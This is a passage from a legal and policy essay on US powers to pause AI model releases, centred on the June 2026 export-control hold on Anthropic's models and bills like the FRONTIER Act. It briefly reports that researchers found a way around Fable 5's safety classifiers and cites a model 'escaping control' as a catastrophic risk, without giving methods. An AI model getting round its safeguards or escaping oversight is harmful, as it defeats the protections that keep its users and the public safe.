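It is less clear whether a customer who only uses a model receives controlled technology. The regulations define a release as an inspection or exchange that reveals technology or source code, and a person who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer, not the weights. A developer could therefore argue that ordinary use is not a deemed export. The government might reply that some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, are themselves controlled technology, or it might rely on its separate power to restrict what Americans do to support foreign weapons programmes. Neither reply would easily justify cutting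 off every foreign user, since most of them never ask for such help.

### Whether the speed is worth it

Advance notice of an export control can defeat its purpose. Chinese buyers could stockpile chips during a comment period of several months, since a company can ship chips within days, unlike the pipelines in *Tennessee Gas*. Model weights can move even faster, and Gibson Dunn reports that the bureau worried anyone could send a copied model around the world instantly. Officials also need to correct mistakes quickly. The A800 was on sale for most of a year before the bureau closed the gap that allowed it, and ordinary rulemaking would probably have taken longer. In some cases the evidence comes from spies, and publishing it could expose them.

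The diffusion rule doesn't fit this justification well. The bureau gave companies 120 days before they had to comply, so it could have taken comments on a proposal for 60 of those days. The coming change of administration probably explains the choice better than fear of a rush to export. An interim rule would already be law when the new officials arrived, whereas they could simply have dropped a proposal. The new officials declined to enforce the rule anyway, and companies then spent 18 months unsure which rules applied to them.

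Private letters carry a greater risk of unfairness than rules. A rule treats competitors alike and shows them what the government is worried about, while a letter lets the government single out one company for a danger that its rivals' products share. Courts would normally check this, but the exemption keeps them from reviewing whether the evidence supports the letter. Supporters can answer that exporters have worked under this system for decades and that Congress knowingly renewed it in 2018. That answer is stronger for chips bound for a foreign military than for a model that Americans use at home, where a licence requirement meant for exports could act as an open-ended ban.

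## June to November 2026: the government hold on Anthropic's models and what followed

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that barred foreigners from using its two newest models without a licence. The company switched off the models for everyone in response, and the department withdrew the restriction 18 days later. The government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

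### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company let a small group of organisations use it to defend their systems. The White House began work on a policy for such models, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

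The President gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". That sharing may happen well before the public gets the model, although summaries usually describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order has no provision for what should happen if the government finds a danger.

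Section 3(c) states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. Critics say the June hold contradicted that promise, and as a matter of policy it did. Legally, however, the clause limits only what agencies can do under that section. It did not affect the Commerce Department's existing export powers, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

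### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of its new model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while the public got Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Government testers had tried Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

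Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report and, on Friday 12 June, contacted Anthropic.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of that day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not specify. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials might have tried persuasion in the morning and issued an ultimatum in the afternoon.

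Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply with the directive. According to the Anthropic source, however, that deadline was given in the phone call and had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived. It is unclear whether the caller was giving formal notice, which the export regulations allow an official to give orally.

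### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have been enough, because students on visas, tourists and foreign engineers on temporary work permits inside the country are foreign persons too. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Violations carried criminal penalties, so the company decided it had to disable both models for all customers.

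The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship. A second order might therefore leave Americans with access, though they would probably have to prove who they were.

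### The legal grounds

Rozenshtein wrote before the letter became public. He correctly expected an is-informed letter but had to guess what it controlled. He considered the model's weights, its dangerous answers or any use of it by foreigners, but Lutnick had restricted the models themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers items that foreign military intelligence services might obtain, and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

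Reuters reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. These reports are compatible because he named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he never explained which military intelligence uses the models would make possible. It also says it is odd that he used a provision about a limited set of countries to restrict people from every country. Mayer Brown sees more factual basis for the restrictions, because the models' reported hacking abilities supported some concern about foreign intelligence services, but it also considers the worldwide scope unprecedented.

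A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

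The Harvard essay considers Commerce's possible reply that access to a model could give away some of the technology, because a rival can ask the model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work back from it to the source code, much as a rival can learn from a model's answers. The comparison is good, but it might not win a lawsuit. After the *FedEx* case, a challenger has to show that Commerce plainly violated the statute, and a judge could find Commerce's reading strained but not plainly wrong.

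### Eighteen days of negotiation

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and talks continued almost daily.

On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the hold. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for Mythos 5 and dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 came back first even though it was the version with fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using it, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

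The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The company explained what had changed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments:

- to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
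- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around the safeguards;
- to provide people and computing power for joint security research;
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Neither account identifies which steps the government insisted on. Anthropic describes its commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. Other developers therefore can't tell whether a better classifier would have been enough, or whether they would also have to promise the government computing power.

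The seriousness of the original problem is also in dispute. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the technique made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that less capable models could find them too. One test in the Amazon report also produced a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company has an interest in playing the problem down, but this claim is specific enough for other researchers with the report to check. If the claim is right, the hold did not keep that particular ability from anyone.

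The government could answer that a small gap in the safeguards may lead to a bigger one, and that it needed a pause to find out. Anthropic itself expects somebody to eventually find a method that defeats such safeguards broadly. That would be a reasonable argument for a short hold on Fable 5, but a weaker one for including Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

### What officials told Congress

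On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts supported the military intelligence finding, who had tested the model, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what it had to do to get the order withdrawn.

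Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said the bureau doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an is-informed letter.

His answer probably holds for the military intelligence ground. It does not address the emerging technology ground, for which the 2018 Act sets out a separate process with review by several agencies and public comment. The four members had asked whether Commerce followed that process and, if not, what allowed Commerce to skip it.

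Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. He would not confirm it, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

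Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government if CAISI held that view by 12 June, but Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached it. Even strong safeguards can have an important gap. CAISI's test report would settle much of this, but the government has not published it.

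### Safety or retaliation

Several commentators suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February and March 2026 the President and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and the judge called the government's record for those earlier actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

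Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Hegseth added to that suspicion by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration's complaints included Anthropic's choice of an outside expert whom officials considered a "radical Democrat", though an expert's politics have no bearing on whether a safeguard works.

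The government responds that it acted as a last resort. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused and put its product ahead of safety. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic had publicly dismissed Amazon's findings. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic called the order a "misunderstanding" and did not allege retaliation.

The quick end to the hold makes a pure vendetta less likely, because officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the order in place for months. They also restrained OpenAI, with which they had no such feud, before the end of the month. But hostility may still have made them quicker to use a drastic measure or less willing to hear Anthropic's side. Published test results would help the public tell an honest safety decision from a punishment, since the two otherwise look much the same.

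### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It said it had shown them to the government in advance and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned to give everyone access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

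OpenAI described only a request, which it was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the executive order. If a company cooperates because of that threat, the procedure is still formally voluntary, but the company's choice is less so.

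The request to OpenAI did less damage than the order to Anthropic because it delayed a launch by 12 days, whereas the order took away a model that people were already using. OpenAI's partners could also start work during the delay. But the request left OpenAI's customers with no official document to read or challenge.

### An unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The White House said it had finished on time but would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

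Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to get it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government turned over 132 pages of records in September. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy and the government then agreed to narrow the request to the framework itself, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme.

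The government answered in a letter dated 30 October, which was reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged material such as internal advice. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government did so despite its September agreement with the group.

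Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend. If the government published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what American officials worry about. These reasons don't obviously apply to who makes the decision, how long a review lasts or how a company can object. FDA publishes its rules for clinical holds, though it keeps most individual cases confidential. The public could not read the rules behind the two 2026 cases, although it knew about the cases themselves.

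### Licensing without a licence

In the August article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Adam Conner argued that these steps together amount to a "de facto licensing system". The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, and Congress never voted for any of this. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to a power with no published limits, which a president could use to help an ally's company or demand changes to what a model says.

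In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still couldn't find out which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer in the programme may still share its models with other governments.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), so the phrase is not only a complaint from the administration's opponents.

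"Licensing" describes how the two companies behaved, but it can mislead about the law. No licensing rule exists, so a developer that releases a model without telling anyone doesn't break one, and the framework covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. In some ways companies are worse off than they would be under a real licensing system, where an applicant normally knows what to submit, gets a decision and can appeal against a refusal. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course: Commerce would publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer could see whether its model was covered. The department could do that under its existing export rules, although it would still be unclear whether remote use is an export.

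### The June hold scored on five features

Older tools in US law suggest five features to look for in a temporary hold: published reasons, a factual record, an expiry date, a deadline for answering the company, and court review. No existing tool has all five in full. The June order had none of them in full, and the request to OpenAI fell even further short.

| Feature | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Request to limit GPT-5.6 |
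|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | No. The letter leaked, and named a risk without supporting facts | No. OpenAI disclosed the request |
| Facts in a record | None public. Kessler said the government had assessed the risk | None public |
| Expiry date | None. It applied "until further notice" | None. OpenAI called it a "short-term step" |
| Deadline for answering the company | Partial. 90 days for a licence application, but none for withdrawing the order | None |
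| Court review | Partial. Courts could ask whether Commerce exceeded its powers, but not whether it misjudged the danger | Doubtful, because there was no order |

The second score is the least certain because officials may have a thorough classified file that would satisfy a judge. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though the company had already reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Judge Bates upheld FDA's hold on Vanda's drug largely because officials had discussed the dog studies before the company sued. A file on Fable 5 would help the government in the same way only if it existed before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

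The hold gets partial credit for having a deadline because the export regulations require the government to resolve a licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply. But a licence would have left the restriction in force and only let Anthropic serve the foreigners covered by the licence. Anthropic had to negotiate to get the order withdrawn, and officials had no deadline for responding. They moved quickly anyway, so the lack of a deadline did little harm in June. A smaller developer, without a chief executive who could meet Lutnick at a summit, might have waited much longer.

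Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperating with the government may work faster than suing it, and 18 days would have been quick for a lawsuit. But Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5, and on 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the government had gone beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

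Commerce lifted the last of the controls a week later, which gives the government a strong argument that the case is moot. Legion could cite *SEC v. Sloan* in response, because the order was in force too briefly for anyone to litigate it fully and Kessler has said the bureau could act again. But Sloan had already faced two long series of suspensions in the same stock. Legion would have to persuade a judge that another sudden order was likely to affect a model it depends on.

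## 2023 to 2026: statutes and bills that could authorise a hold on a model release

The good-cause exemption lets an agency skip a procedure, but the agency still needs a law that lets it stop a release. No federal statute expressly gives anyone that power over AI models. Officials can stretch an older law to cover them, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026, or ask Congress for a new one.

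### What the older statutes allow

Two years before the June hold, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, surveyed the options in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the government could use existing law to track and license AI hardware, training and release. Their short answer was "no", but they were asking about a complete licensing system, which is far more than a hold on one model for a few weeks. They also declined to estimate how any particular use of existing law would fare in court.

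The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the government get what it needs for national defence. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and prioritise them. Title III lets the government pay for production, and Title VII, among other things, lets officials collect information from industry. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers to report on how they trained, secured and tested their most powerful models. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

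Critics of Biden's order said that the Act was about production, "not restriction". Bullock and colleagues thought this a dubious objection to a reporting duty, since the Act expressly lets the President obtain information. The objection would be much stronger against a hold. Bullock and colleagues also thought the government was reasonably likely to use Title I for some form of AI oversight. Officials might, for instance, direct a developer's computing capacity to defence work first, which could leave too little to launch a new model. But that would delay the release only as a side effect, and the developer could still publish the weights.

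*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) concluded a month before the June hold that the Act was a poor basis even for compulsory testing. It would be an even weaker basis for a ban. Congress had also last renewed the Act only until September 2025, so officials would need to check that the title they wanted to use was still in force.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 comes closer to authorising a hold. Once the President declares a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he may "prevent or prohibit" imports and exports, or block them "during the pendency of an investigation". The second power closely resembles a temporary hold. The Center for American Progress (2024) listed IEEPA and the Defense Production Act among the powers the White House could use on AI.

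The Supreme Court read IEEPA more narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, when six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The government had called tariffs a milder form of the import bans that IEEPA allows, but the Court thought them different in kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

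That reasoning does little to weaken the legal case for a hold, because a hold is a prohibition. The harder problem is whom the President may restrict. The Court described IEEPA's powers as ways to sanction foreigners or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and an American company releasing a model to American users fits neither description. Officials could reply that foreign spies might misuse the model or that foreigners own shares in the company, but those arguments would extend IEEPA to much of the domestic economy.

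IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that a model's answers, and perhaps its weights, are information too. Biden used IEEPA more cautiously in his 2023 order. In *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he told Congress that he relied on it for two subsections, which dealt with foreigners renting American computing power.

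Export control law clearly lets the government require a licence before a company sends controlled weights abroad. Bullock and colleagues correctly expected officials to make more use of it on AI. But export law gives the government no direct power over an American citizen using a model at home. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer that can check would be free to keep serving Americans, including any criminals.

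The remaining options are weaker. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President shut down some electronic devices, possibly including computers, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought the President was unlikely to use it for AI, and Ball and Frazier dismissed that use as a stretch that courts would probably reject. The government can also put safety conditions in its own contracts, but a developer that doesn't want the contract can ignore them.

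### The major questions doctrine

An agency that stretches an old statute also risks losing under the major questions doctrine, which helped defeat the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's vaccine-or-test rule. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency set limits that coal plants could not meet just by running more cleanly, so their owners would have had to shift production to gas, wind or solar power.

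The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the word "system" was too vague to let the EPA decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. The agency had claimed this power under a little-used section, and Congress had repeatedly considered similar schemes without enacting them. The Court requires "clear congressional authorization" in such cases. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had chosen a broad word so that the agency could deal with unforeseen problems.

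A hold on one model for a few weeks would be much smaller than a plan to change how the country makes electricity. Customers could use other models in the meantime, and the developer would lose some sales but keep the product. The government would also argue that national security is different, and could cite Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy.

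These arguments would probably fail for a domestic hold under the Defense Production Act or IEEPA. The Supreme Court considers how much power an agency's reading of a law would give it, as well as what the agency has done so far. If the 1950 Act let officials stop one American model, it would let them stop every model, and nobody had found that power in it for more than 70 years. A short time limit doesn't solve this problem. In August 2021 the Court ended a pandemic ban on evictions that had only about five weeks left to run, because the health agency's reading of its 1944 statute would have given the agency almost unlimited authority.

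*Learning Resources* further weakened the national security argument. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine to an emergency statute about foreign threats, though no other justice joined that part of the opinion. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and saw no need for the doctrine. An agency defending a hold would have to persuade at least some of these six justices, and its safest basis would be a statute that plainly mentions what the agency wants to do.

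Export controls are less vulnerable to the doctrine, because Congress clearly authorised them and officials have used them for decades. They would become seriously vulnerable if the government used them as a standing system for approving releases inside the United States.

### The 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered Congress a complete regulatory system, including a new agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. A panel of three officials would decide each application within 60 days, so the agency could block a release through its ordinary process by refusing a permit. Developers could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

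Under Section 16, the President could declare an emergency over an AI-related national security risk for up to a year, and a longer one would need Congress's approval. During the emergency, officials could suspend permits, seize weights or stop all frontier development. Anyone who ignored an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years.

Green-Lowe (2024), who ran the Center for AI Policy, gave a shorter limit in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*. Replying to a critic who had said that the powers lasted six months, he wrote that they would lapse after two months without the President's approval. His account is consistent with the longer limit if the agency could act first and the President could then extend the emergency to a year.

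Even two months is a long time for a power this broad. The bill's standard, an "imminent major security risk", resembles the wording the Supreme Court approved for temporary drug bans in *Touby*. But the bill would let officials halt a whole industry, while the drug agency can ban only the substance it has studied.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before the public can use them. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its response.

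The evaluation would still cause some delay. The law would set a deadline, though the company didn't propose a length, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. This resembles the 30-day wait before a drug trial, except that the Food and Drug Administration can impose a hold during those days. If CAISI found that a model helps people make biological weapons, it would have to rely on the developer or public pressure to stop the release.

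Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, points out that the requirement would matter only as much as CAISI's capacity allowed, because an agency with too few testers would keep missing its deadlines. Khan contrasts the plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Two days after Anthropic published its plan, the government ordered the company to cut off its own models. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed a middle course between the two plans. It would rely mainly on published standards, but the government could use a "residual emergency authority", subject to prompt court review, if a threat developed faster than the standards could address.

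### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed hold power is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its text is dated 22 July, three weeks after the Anthropic hold ended. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. That draft would have required private auditors to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Attorney General, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July text would instead give them 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could stop the model.

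The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

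The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. A developer would certainly argue for a stricter reading. Developers also often defend a model by saying that others can do the same things, as Anthropic did in June when it said that eight other models could produce the same hacking demonstration. That defence might be weaker under the bill, which excludes publicly available information only if the public can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

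An order would work in two stages:

- **Provisional order.** The Secretary could issue this on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another one without materially different facts.
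- **Final order.** This would need a written finding with its factual basis, and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding on the facts as they then stood.

The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. If the developer asked on the first day, it would have a decision by about day 30, and the provisional order would end a week later unless a final order replaced it. The developer could also apply at any time to have an order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to respond.

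These deadlines address several complaints about clinical holds. A hold would end unless the Secretary acted to continue it, and every order would have to list the conditions for ending it. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer and judge the result. A provisional order and one final order could together delay a developer by 135 days, and the Secretary could keep a model off the market for years by renewing the final order.

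The court provisions protect developers less. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days and could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary held a model for 45 days and then let the provisional order lapse, the developer could never get a ruling on the evidence. The bill preserves constitutional claims against the Act or the Secretary's authority, but perhaps not against an individual order.

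The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This seems meant to prevent another order like the one in June. The government could try to get round it by giving a different reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models, and a future Secretary might call that an export problem rather than a catastrophic risk. The developer could sue under the Act and argue that the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

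A separate provision requires the Commerce Department to write its regulations under section 553 of the APA. The department would normally have to take comments first, but it could claim good cause to skip that step. The hold power doesn't depend on those regulations, so the Secretary could use it as soon as the bill became law.

| | Center for AI Policy, 2024 | OpenAI, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
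|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a release | New agency, by refusing a permit; the agency or President in an emergency | Nobody | Secretary of Commerce |
| Required finding | Imminent major security risk, for emergency action | None | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Time limit | Two months without presidential approval; up to a year with it | Developer may release once CAISI's deadline passes | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
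| Appeal | For permits, a board and then the courts | Not needed | Hearing within the department; courts only after a final order |

### The case against a hold power

Ball and Frazier argue that the government can get most of the benefit without compelling developers. Leading developers already let CAISI test their models, and might agree to do so two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that a model had a serious hacking ability, it could warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has a fund to help hospitals, local governments and others protect their systems. Developers would have good reason to take part, because none wants to be the company that skipped the test before a major attack.

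This delay works best for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the extra weeks to fix their software. It would help less with a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, since people cannot be made resistant to such weapons in three weeks. The delay also depends on every developer agreeing to wait. Ball and Frazier were writing in May, before the government showed how much pressure it could put on a company that refused.

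Others fear that officials would misuse the power. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz thought the charge overblown but shared some of the worry, writing that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency will create emergencies to do so. He still supported an emergency power, because he expected a president facing a dangerous model to act anyway and call the action something else.

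The June hold supports his point, because the government stopped two models without a statute written for the purpose. Rejecting a hold power would therefore not by itself protect developers from holds. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it. A statute could at least force officials to write down their reasons. But the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary stop a company's internal development, which the June order did not expressly do, and an official who wanted to punish a company could do more damage with that power.

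Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and that even tests for weapons risks vary. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for one. This creates a bad incentive, because a Secretary who published no methods could issue a final order without an assessment. Courts might correct for this by doubting orders issued without tests, though judges tend to defer to agencies on uncertain science.

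### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their leaders will then decide which AI bills get a vote, but any bill would need President Trump's signature.

If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act by early January, the bill dies with the old Congress and someone would have to introduce it again. Democrats who objected to the treatment of Anthropic may like the clause that makes the bill's procedure the only one. Trump has a reason to oppose the bill, because it would limit a power his officials have already used. Congress could override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump might still sign the bill, since a clear statute would be much easier to defend in court than Lutnick's letter.

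State law is another obstacle. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text would indefinitely block state rules on safety reports, audits and incident reporting, and states that have already passed such laws will probably resist. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which is the less controversial part of the bill. Congress could pass that part and drop the emergency orders. Doing so would also remove the clause limiting the President, and the Commerce Department could keep using export controls.

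## A temporary hold on a model release, designed and tested against the case law

Suppose Congress gives a new AI safety agency the power to delay the release of a model. The agency may do so only if it finds that the release would make a mass-casualty attack substantially easier, and it may not delay any model for more than 75 days. The statute lets the agency ask a federal court to confirm a hold and requires the court to rule within 15 days. It leaves the rest of the procedure to the agency and doesn't exempt the agency from the APA. With a statute this clear, a developer could hardly argue that the agency lacked statutory authority, the argument that defeated OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule. The developer could still object that the agency lacked good cause, denied it due process or violated the First Amendment.

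### An invented case

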